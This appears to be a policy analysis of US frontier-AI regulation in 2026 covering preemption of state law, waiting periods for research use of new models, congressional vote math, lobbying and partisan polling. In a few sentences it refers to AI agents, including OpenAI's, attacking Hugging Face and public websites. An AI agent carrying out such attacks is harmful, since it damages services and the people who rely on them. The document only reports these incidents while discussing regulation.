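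This would suit frontier AI in some ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a stricter law there could cover much of the frontier without other states passing anything. Companies would not face a third or fourth standard. The weakness is that the federal government can revoke the waiver. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked three of California's, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. If a state needed federal permission for a longer AI waiting period, an administration that opposed slowing down would be the least likely to grant it, and that is when the state rule would matter most.

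The federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear power, while states decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. In 1976 California passed a law barring new nuclear plants until the federal government had a proven way to dispose of their waste, and the state has not approved one since. An electricity company sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court upheld the law. A ban based on safety would have intruded on federal authority, but the court accepted California's economic argument that unsolved waste problems could make plants expensive and unreliable.

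Under an arrangement for AI similar to the one for nuclear power, a state could not impose a waiting period for safety reasons, but it could refuse a data centre because it would raise local electricity bills. A company refused in California could build in Texas, and a model trained there would serve Californians equally well, whereas a region's electricity supply depends much more on nearby plants. The arrangement would therefore give a single state very little influence over the pace of AI, unless many others also refused to host data centres.

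It would also tempt states to disguise their motives, which judges do not always want to investigate. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), three of the six justices who upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining objected to searching for a hidden safety purpose. But mining on private land was entirely outside the field reserved for federal regulation, so a state that directly regulated how companies train models could not count on judges to show the same restraint.

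### A 75-day federal wait and a 180-day California wait

Suppose Congress makes frontier developers wait 75 days before using a significantly more capable model in AI research, and preserves stricter state rules. California then passes a law that extends the wait to 180 days for research in the state. A company finishes training such a model on 1 March 2028. Under the federal rule, its researchers can start using the model on 15 May, but those in California have to wait until 28 August.

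| Company | Must wait 75 days? | Must wait 180 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in San Francisco, chips in Texas | Yes | Yes, because staff use the model in California |
| Researchers in Seattle, customers in California | Yes | No, unless California also bars the sale of models developed after a shorter wait |
| Researchers in Austin, no business in California | Yes | No |

The San Francisco company could move its researchers to Seattle, or keep them where they are and have colleagues in Austin run the new model for them. A judge would then have to decide whether reading the results in San Francisco counts as using the model there. California could avoid that dispute with a sales rule like its pork rule, but the rule would reach much further into other states and be harder to defend.

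The company could obey both laws by waiting until 28 August, so it could not claim that doing so was impossible. It would probably rely on *Geier* and argue that Congress chose 75 days to balance safety against competition with China. It would also argue that making every model wait another 105 days placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. If the state had copied a clause in SB 53 that makes the law give way to conflicting federal contracts, the company might also cite a Pentagon contract that required its newest model.

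The court would have to decide what the savings clause covers, whether Congress meant 75 days as a minimum or a deliberate balance, and how much of the regulated research takes place in California. It would reach the Commerce Clause only if the state law survived preemption and Congress had not clearly authorised longer waits. California should win if federal law clearly authorises longer waits and the state's rule covers only research inside its borders, but the result would be hard to predict if the savings clause were vague and the state banned sales.

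The timing of the lawsuit could matter more than its outcome. The company would ask for a preliminary injunction as soon as the law passed. If it got one, it could follow the 75-day rule while the case and appeals continued, which might take a year or two. Even if it eventually lost, it could train several more generations of models in that time.

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much California's rule would slow development if it took effect. With 40% of progress dependent on the newest model, the 75-day wait cut yearly growth in models' time horizon from 10-fold to 7.1-fold, and a 180-day wait would cut it to 5.8-fold. The extra 105 days would therefore slow growth less than the first 75. But if a Seattle company with the 75-day wait started level with a San Francisco company with the 180-day wait, the Seattle company's models would have a time horizon about 22% longer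 after a year. The San Francisco company would then have a strong reason to move, and the frontier as a whole would tend to advance at the Seattle company's pace.

### Extra rules, pressure on Congress or insurance

The limits in state law do very little to slow frontier development today. A strict state waiting period could slow it more, but companies could fight it in court or move their researchers, and they would have a new reason to lobby for preemption. Someone who mainly wants a longer wait would do better to seek it from Congress.

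State laws influence Congress. FRONTIER's threshold for a catastrophic risk is the one California enacted ten months earlier. It is less clear whether this influence slows development. Companies that dislike state rules may accept a stronger federal law to escape them, or they may persuade Congress to override state laws and replace them with little. Current state laws are also too mild to push companies into accepting a stronger federal law, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill seems to confirm.

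As far as pace is concerned, the best reason to preserve state law is that states could step in if federal enforcement is weak. Existing state laws already provide part of this backup. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal rule, and breaking the federal rule then also violates state law. Illinois goes further and can accept a federal law in place of its whole act, provided the federal law also requires comparable audits. In each case, the state attorney general could act on a failure that federal officials had chosen to ignore.

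States could extend this idea to a waiting period by copying the federal one exactly. A 75-day rule in California would add no delay while federal officials enforced theirs, and if they stopped, it would still bind the companies with researchers in the state. It would be much easier to defend than a 180-day rule, since a company could hardly claim that the same number of days upset the balance Congress had chosen. Even a federal ceiling might allow it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state duties that matched the federal ones, although the federal statute overrode any that differed.

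California would need to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model. It could learn this by subpoena, as it has sought to do with OpenAI. It would also need a stronger penalty than SB 53's, because a company would gladly pay $1 million to gain 75 days on its rivals. The state should be able to ask a judge to stop the research until the wait is over.

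## Whether dropping preemption loses more votes than it gains

A state can set a longer waiting period than the federal one, or copy it, only if Congress lets it. Supporters of preemption say that no frontier bill can pass without Republican votes, and that winning those votes requires overriding state law. Critics answer that preemption loses more votes than it gains. Congress has rejected or shelved every preemption proposal since 2025, but neither chamber has voted on a frontier bill without preemption, so the critics' alternative is largely untested.

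### The two attempts in 2025

In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for Trump's tax and spending bill, which included the ten-year moratorium. Few members were voting mainly on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

In the Senate, the opposition came from both parties. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium from the start. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked for its removal. Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted Ted Cruz's five-year version, then decided it did not protect children well enough and moved to strike it. Cruz himself voted with her. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep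 the moratorium.

The 99–1 result exaggerates the opposition, because senators had little reason to defend a measure its sponsor had abandoned. Republicans held 53 seats and needed only 50 votes to keep the moratorium in the bill. If every Democrat was against it, Cruz's retreat suggests that at least four Republicans were too.

Steve Scalise's attempt to add preemption to the defence bill that November failed for similar reasons. Governor Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected, as did the Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, and Democrats had no reason to help. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December, and Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws a few days later.

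Neither attempt to pass preemption offered safety advocates anything substantial in return, so the failures are good evidence that preemption alone cannot pass but weak evidence about whether a bargain with strong federal rules could. The attempts also showed that some Republicans dislike preemption because they want their own states to be able to regulate AI. Dropping it could win over those who also want federal rules.

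### The bargains of 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan designed their June draft, GAAIA, to draw less opposition. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft concentrated on developers of frontier models and left most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope. Employers and banks therefore had much less reason to lobby against it.

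The draft still divided House Democrats. Preemption made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what the party was doing about AI. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

The July FRONTIER Act, with its narrower preemption of state law, had three sponsors from each party. Saxena counted eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer, one of which would impose the same kinds of duties on developers of advanced AI. This kind of compromise can therefore get through a committee, but none of the eleven bills had reached the floor by mid-September.

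Preemption doesn't explain that delay. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker who controlled the House schedule, supports preemption. He opposed the federal rules that would accompany it, saying that AI companies "can self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Johnson had ruled out action before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. The House still passed a bill that week asking state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of their new power supply.

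The Senate negotiations between John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar broke down even faster. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill the following week. By the next day Cantwell had publicly objected, and the talks faced "a rocky road ahead" (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By 29 September they were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

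Cantwell opposed preemption only if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing and "real safeguards". Klobuchar was already willing to negotiate over a draft that would override state laws. Some Democrats would therefore accept preemption in exchange for strong rules. The Senate talks failed because the two parties could not agree on how strong the rules should be, and removing preemption would not have settled that disagreement.

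### Bills without a trade over state law

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that contains no bargain over state law. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. In September 2026, after swarms of AI agents had broken into public websites, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. According to Solender, they wrote that Congress could not delay "much longer" and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

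They did not get their vote. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Even that modest request put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley also promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

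His bill suggests that Congress could also say nothing about state law. Supporters and opponents of preemption could both vote for such a bill, each hoping the courts would later agree with them. Silence might win a few votes, but it would leave developers and states with the uncertainty over conflict preemption that a savings clause is meant to reduce.

The three frontier bills of late 2026 go further by explicitly preserving stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but it has reduced Republican support for the bills. The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors, while Trahan's revision has none. MONITOR has no Republican backer either, and SAFE has one, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

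Comparing the two versions of FRONTIER is the closest we have to a direct test of whether dropping preemption loses votes. The comparison is imperfect because Trahan released the new version after an election that had changed what each party could expect from waiting, and because Republicans may also dislike her other revisions. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new bill. He has supported preemption in every form since the 2025 moratorium, but he accepted a much narrower override in July than in June. If he joined a bill with no override, that would be the best sign yet that other Republicans could follow.

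### The votes from January 2027

Losing Republican sponsors matters less now that Democrats have won both chambers. They will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, up from 47. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson's Newsweek analysis, gives NBC's House estimate as 259 Democrats to 176 Republicans. The table shows the case where every member votes and Democrats stay united.

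| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

A bill that every Democrat supports now needs four Republicans to end debate, down from 13 in the old Senate. A bill that only Republicans support has become much harder to pass, because all 44 Republicans would need 16 Democrats to join them. The election has therefore made it more important to keep Democrats together, which is easier without preemption.

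Dropping preemption could still be a mistake in a close vote. Suppose a bill with a narrow override would win 48 Democrats and 14 Republicans, for 62 votes. Without the override, it might gain the other eight Democrats but lose eleven Republicans, and fail with 59. These numbers are invented, but they show that uniting the Democrats is not enough if almost every Republican treats preemption as essential.

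Trump's veto is the bigger obstacle. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies legislative gridlock, told Newsweek that a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more, because so few senators sit near the middle. If 12 Republicans joined all 56 Democrats, the bill would have 68 votes, one more than the 67 needed to override a veto. But if the concessions that attracted those Republicans drove away two Democrats, the bill would fall one vote short.

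If Trump would sign the bill, Democrats can look for the four Republicans who want the least in return. If he wouldn't, they need a quarter of the Senate's Republicans, and a bill that leaves every state free to go further seems unlikely to win that many without a major change in the party's position.

The argument that a bill returns power from the president to Congress could win Republican votes without preemption. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Newsweek that veto-proof coalitions were no longer inconceivable, especially for proposals of this kind. The sponsors of SAFE and MONITOR could make this argument if their final texts put firm limits on the administration's discretion over AI models.

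### Where individual Republicans stand

Maloy is the only Republican who has publicly backed one of the three bills that preserve stronger state laws. Several other Republicans have supported some federal AI safety rule, but they may not accept one that lets states set stricter rules.

| Republican | Record on AI law | Likely view of a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Celeste Maloy, House | Co-wrote SAFE | Supports it |
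| Josh Hawley, Senate | Opposed preemption in 2025; wants federal testing and liability | Probably open to it |
| Nathaniel Moran, House | Sponsors a "kill switch" bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu | Uncertain |
| John Kennedy, Senate | Wants developers to build in a shutdown mechanism | Uncertain |
| Marsha Blackburn, Senate | Led the vote against the moratorium, then drafted a bill with partial preemption | Probably wants some override |
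| Jay Obernolte, House | Wrote two bills that trade preemption for federal duties | Still negotiating |
| John Thune, Senate | Negotiated a draft that would override state AI laws | Probably opposed |
| Ted Cruz, Senate | Led the push for the moratorium and worked on the same draft | Opposed |
| Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise, House | Favour preemption and few federal duties | Opposed |

The Republicans who might have been easiest to persuade are leaving. Tillis, who is retiring, voted for the moratorium but publicly disagreed with Trump's dismissal of AI risk and was willing to write some industry rules into law. Susan Collins of Maine, who often worked with Democrats, lost her seat. According to *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik, 2026), Republicans will hold only three seats in states that Trump won by less than ten points, one each in North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The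 other 41 Republican senators have less to fear from Democratic voters and more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger.

Even so, four votes are not many. Hawley could be one. The other three would probably have to be senators who care more about their states' powers than about the industry's wish for a single standard, or who expect difficult elections. Republican governors could help, because several fought preemption in 2025 and a senator can cite a governor's support at home.

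### Committees and the Senate calendar

A bill first has to get through committee, and several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee covers interstate commerce, the Science Committee oversees the agency that contains CAISI, and the Judiciary Committee deals with liability. SAFE touches all three subjects. The other proposals would give more committees a claim, because Hawley and Blumenthal would put testing in the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

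Each committee can ask for changes before it lets a bill proceed, and a chair may prefer a weaker bill that keeps power in their own committee to a stronger one that another committee controls. Preemption is another likely source of dispute in the Senate. If Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, becomes its chair, she could block a draft like Cruz's before it reaches the full Senate.

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up with the technology. He proposed it in a 19 November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Lieu has privately suggested something similar for the House, according to Solender.

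A select committee could bring staff and expertise together, but it would speed up a bill only if it had the power to write one. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend. Hickenlooper says his would "complement" the existing committees, which suggests that they would keep control of legislation and that the new committee could add another round of hearings. His letter also asks the next majority leader for a plan from the first day, including strong outside evaluation of models and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a plan would probably help a bill's chances more than the new committee would, because the majority leader decides what the Senate debates.

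One contested bill can take up a week or two of the Senate's time. After a leader files a motion to end debate, senators must wait until the second day of session after that to vote on it, and opponents can then use up to 30 more hours. The leader may have to do this once to take up the bill and again to finish it. In September 2026 John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no prospect of a vote on AI legislation given the party's other priorities. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Rick Scott of Florida asking, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after he listed unfinished work such as the budget.

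Democrats will face the same limits, and after two years in the minority they will have their own priorities. The draft that Thune and Klobuchar discussed in 2026 built on a bill they got through committee in the previous Congress. That bill did not become law, even though it had support from both parties and a sponsor in each party's leadership.

### Divisions among Democrats

Members of the Democratic majority also want very different laws, from Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence to Trahan's revised bill, which sets no binding standards. Hickenlooper's list includes competition and open-source models, which are hard to reconcile with strict licensing because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported in late November that Senate Democrats were still debating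 how to proceed.

Kondik counts 18 Democratic senators from states that Trump won in 2024. If six of them refused to support a strict bill, the leadership would need ten Republicans instead of four to end debate. Democrats can lose 41 votes in the House and still pass a bill, but 59 of their members will represent districts that Trump won.

Those members don't necessarily oppose AI regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that Sherrod Brown won his Senate race in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Voters approved limits on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions. But someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill and have no view on how long a company should wait before using a new model in research. Brown's win gives him a reason to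 vote for rules on data centres, but it is much weaker evidence of how he would vote on SAFE.

Preemption would make these disagreements worse. A Democrat from California would have to explain to constituents why Congress had overridden their state's law. Leaving state law alone avoids that argument and makes a weak federal bill easier to accept, because members who wanted stricter rules can still seek them from a state. This is probably the best political reason to start from a federal floor. Democrats can offer a narrow override later if they need it to win Republican votes, but if they start with one, they will have to spend the early months defending it to their own members.

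### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies that lobbied for preemption now frighten members of Congress less than they did. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favour light national rules. But in February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

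*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered in the general election, while PACs that favour safety rules "won big". Newton concluded that pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk got almost nothing for their money. He put the spending at nearly half a billion dollars, but the summary of his article doesn't make clear whether that was Musk's share or the total.

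These results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won in so many Republican states that almost any group supporting Republicans in close races would have done badly. Safety groups that supported Democrats would have looked successful for the same reason. Hashim himself writes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

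Members of Congress may be influenced more by what they believe the money can do than by what it achieved. A senator who thinks Leading the Future can't defeat anyone will find it easier to vote against preemption. But that belief could change quickly. A super PAC's money has more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known, and most of the Republicans whose votes Democrats need hold seats where the primary is the only serious contest. Veronica Irwin of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, expects AI spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed that of the midterms.

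Hashim expects companies to oppose regulation less, because they now have to deal with a Democratic Congress and perhaps, after 2028, a Democratic president. Several of their leaders had asked for a slowdown before the election. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never before seen an industry ask for regulation. But Anthropic, which asked for federal rules, also circulated a draft that would override state frontier laws. A company's support for "regulation" is therefore of limited use to sponsors of a federal floor until the company says whether it would accept stricter state laws.

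### A separate bill, a defence bill or a crisis

A separate bill would give Congress the most time to write careful rules, and members would have to vote openly on them. It would also be the easiest kind of bill to stop. Four Republicans could get it through the Senate, but a veto would block it unless many more voted to override.

Budget reconciliation is a poor way to regulate AI. Democrats could perhaps use it to fund CAISI, but not to impose a waiting period, which is not a budget measure. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too. Binder expects reconciliation to be more "a messaging tool" than a way to make law.

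Attaching frontier rules to the annual defence bill would make them harder for Trump to veto, since he would have to reject the whole bill. He did veto the defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had not repealed a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. Both chambers overrode him within days, by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Many Republicans who would not have defied him over technology policy alone did so to protect the military budget.

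In the defence bill, Democrats could also offer Republicans something other than preemption in exchange for their votes, such as a base or a weapons programme. But the committees in charge protect the bill from disputes that could stop it from passing. Preemption failed for that reason in 2025, and a federal floor could too. Congress also usually finishes the bill in December, so frontier rules would probably have to wait a year.

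A serious incident could move Congress much faster. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender points out that large bipartisan laws, such as the 2022 gun safety law, now tend to follow crises. President Joe Biden signed that law a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, more than the new Senate would need to override a veto of a frontier bill.

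Gun violence had already caused many such moments, though, and most led to no law. In AI, the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company employees led to hearings, letters and new bills, but News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. To change enough Republican votes, an incident would probably have to injure many people or disrupt something most Americans use.

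The gun law was also modest, because negotiators kept only what they could agree on quickly. After an AI disaster, Congress would most easily pass a simple emergency power to halt models. A cap on research computation needs far more detail, and members are unlikely to draft one in a month. Sponsors who want a crisis law to affect the pace of development should therefore have the text of a cap ready beforehand. They might also find it easier to defend a federal floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, since few members would want to cancel state safety laws just after a disaster.

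### Forecasts of passage

On 4 November 2026, the day after the election, Hashim forecast that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might sign it, because the election defeat could lead him to replace his advisers and because companies would resist less. But the bill Hashim described would still override some state law, though with "narrower preemption language".

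His forecast requires three things to go well. Suppose the House has a 95% chance of passing such a bill and the Senate, if the House does, a 60% chance. For the whole forecast to have even odds, the chance that Trump signs the bill or Congress overrides him would have to be

0.5 / (0.95 × 0.6) = 0.88

or 88%. That seems too high for a president who has been so inconsistent about AI. Someone who thinks the Senate is nearly certain to pass the bill could accept a lower figure, but it would still have to be above 50%.

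Other observers are more cautious. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs programme at George Washington University, told Newsweek that he did not see "a lot of room for bipartisan legislating right now" and expected investigations to come first. He meant Congress in general, and AI has more support in both parties than most subjects. Newton, like Schiff, cites Congress's failure to regulate social media. On 7 December 2026 Smith wrote that the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Either a floor or a narrow override would fit that prediction.

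Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, according to Smith. That loss does not show that investors expected a frontier law. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs was warning investors at the time about temporary bans on data centres, which could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. States and towns can impose those bans without Congress.

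## How political talk about AI danger affects the odds

For Hashim's forecast of an early federal law to come true, either Trump must sign the law or a quarter of the Senate's Republicans must defy him. How politicians talk about the dangers of AI could change the odds of either. Warnings might persuade some Republicans that Congress has to act, or convince them that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

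### The competing messages

Bernie Sanders makes the most alarming case. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", although this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He claimed that experts think AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*). He conceded that such fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

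Sanders plans to reintroduce his and Casar's ban in January. He will probably chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which would let him call hearings, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since. Other Democrats are wary of it. In August, Axios asked possible presidential candidates about his pause, and they avoided the question (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). But Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that the idea is gaining support among rising progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan.

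Trump has called the danger a hoax. On 14 September he described himself as "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump listed these fears with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. His supporters have heard that list for a decade, so they can reject the warnings without studying AI.

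The race with China is a more flexible argument because politicians can use it whether or not they think AI is dangerous. Trump said the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI was China. But a senator who accepts that AI is dangerous can still oppose a slowdown by arguing that China would not slow down too. Politicians can also repeat Mike Johnson's plea not to "smother American innovation" without taking a position on whether AI could cause extinction.

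Politicians in both parties warn about AI's effects on jobs and children. A report from Sanders's office warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. A month later Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told his podcast listeners that technology companies would use them until the robots were ready and then "toss you aside like trash" (Fortune, 2025). Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have made similar arguments about children. Some on the populist right are therefore alarmed about AI, though Bannon's listeners may want protection from layoffs more than a waiting period for research models.

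David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, claims that somebody is manufacturing the panic and, according to Basu, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated campaign linked to the election and to the threat from open-source AI. People who make this charge usually say that leading companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot meet. Trump undercut this claim of self-interest by asking why an industry's leaders would seek regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

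Some suspicion is still reasonable, because Anthropic's leaked draft included preemption. But the charge is weak against SAFE, since a company looking for favourable rules would be unlikely to choose a bill that put government testers in its offices and let every state pass stricter laws.

### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump's position was inconsistent from the start. In his 14 September posts, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). At about the same time, he told reporters "we can put guardrails", then complained about "negative forces" raising the subject (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026).

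Two weeks later six companies signed Trump's accord, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

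Over those two months he moved from denying the danger to saying that somebody should manage it, but his position on binding rules changed much less. His accord, his task force and the June order against Anthropic suggest that he is comfortable with safeguards he controls. He might sign a bill that gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power and paid for more testing, especially if he could present it as his own policy. He would probably veto a fixed waiting period or a cap on research computation, because either would limit his discretion and look like the slowdown he attacked in September.

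Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any AI bill Congress passes, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That prediction is slightly overstated, since administration officials were willing to switch off two Anthropic models in June. But Trump rejected "robust regulation" two weeks after his party lost both chambers of Congress, which counts against Hashim's suggestion that defeat would soften his position.

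His shift could affect Republican votes more than his own decision to sign a bill. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that Trump's support for AI leaders had left Republicans without "any room to maneuver". A Republican senator who backed mandatory testing in September was contradicting the president. By late November the same senator could quote Trump's "I don't mind guardrails" and claim to be carrying out his wishes, though another post about hoaxes would take away that defense.

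### Two hypotheses about alarm

One hypothesis, which may be called the agenda hypothesis, is that frightening warnings force Congress to pay attention, and members of both parties respond because the danger threatens everyone. Another, the partisan-marker hypothesis, is that when one party's politicians repeat the warnings and the other's mock them, a person's view of AI safety becomes a sign of which party they support. Republicans would then oppose even rules they might otherwise like.

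| What to look at | Agenda hypothesis | Partisan-marker hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Republican voters' concern | Rises as the warnings spread | Stalls or falls once Trump dismisses them |
| Gap between the parties | Stays the same or shrinks | Widens |
| New bills and caucuses | Attract members of both parties | Attract mostly Democrats |
| An endorsement by Trump | Changes few minds about a bill | Changes many, in both directions |

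Both could be partly right. Alarm might win a bill its first Republican sponsors and later make it harder to recruit the rest.

### What the polls show by party

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Four of the polls gave results by party.

| Poll | Sample | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
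|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow or stop development | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 |

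Republican concern was 54% in both Fox's January poll and AP-NORC's later poll, which began ten days after Trump's posts. Democratic concern was 12 points higher in the later poll. The comparison is rough because Fox asked voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. Still, the results fit neither hypothesis neatly. The partisan gap more than doubled, as the partisan-marker hypothesis predicts, but the increase came from Democrats becoming more worried.

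Party figures are also less precise than national ones. A November survey of 1,705 adults by Ipsos (2026) had a margin of error of 2.4 points for the whole sample and 4.6 for Republicans. A difference of four or five points between two polls' Republican figures may therefore be only sampling error, but the gap between the parties in the autumn polls is much too large to explain that way.

The parties had begun to separate well before September. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The rise was ten points among Democrats and eleven among independents, which implies a smaller rise among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris poll, but by May 2026 Democrats' opinions had become much worse and Republicans'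 had improved. OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July, so the alarm that followed cannot have caused this gap. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry is a more likely cause.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the two days after Trump's September posts, is the best available evidence of their effect. It found that 73% of Republicans put safety first in AI and 18% put innovation first. Although 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure about it. His posts had not made dismissing AI risk a test of party loyalty by then, but two days is a short time, and the unsure 42% could still come to agree with him.

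AP-NORC's results on trust fit the partisan-marker hypothesis less well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. If AI already marked party identity, far fewer people would trust neither party.

### Regulation, a slowdown and state authority

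Support for safety rules in general is high among Republicans. ARI (2026), which campaigns for such rules, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May and found that 85% favoured independent audits of advanced AI companies. Half wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and another 41% wanted government approval before release. Only 9% chose neither, but the question offered no lighter form of oversight.

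*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, used a tougher method. For most policies, it made respondents choose between the policy and the strongest objection to it. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the wording, and 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, which helps SAFE more than it helps Sanders.

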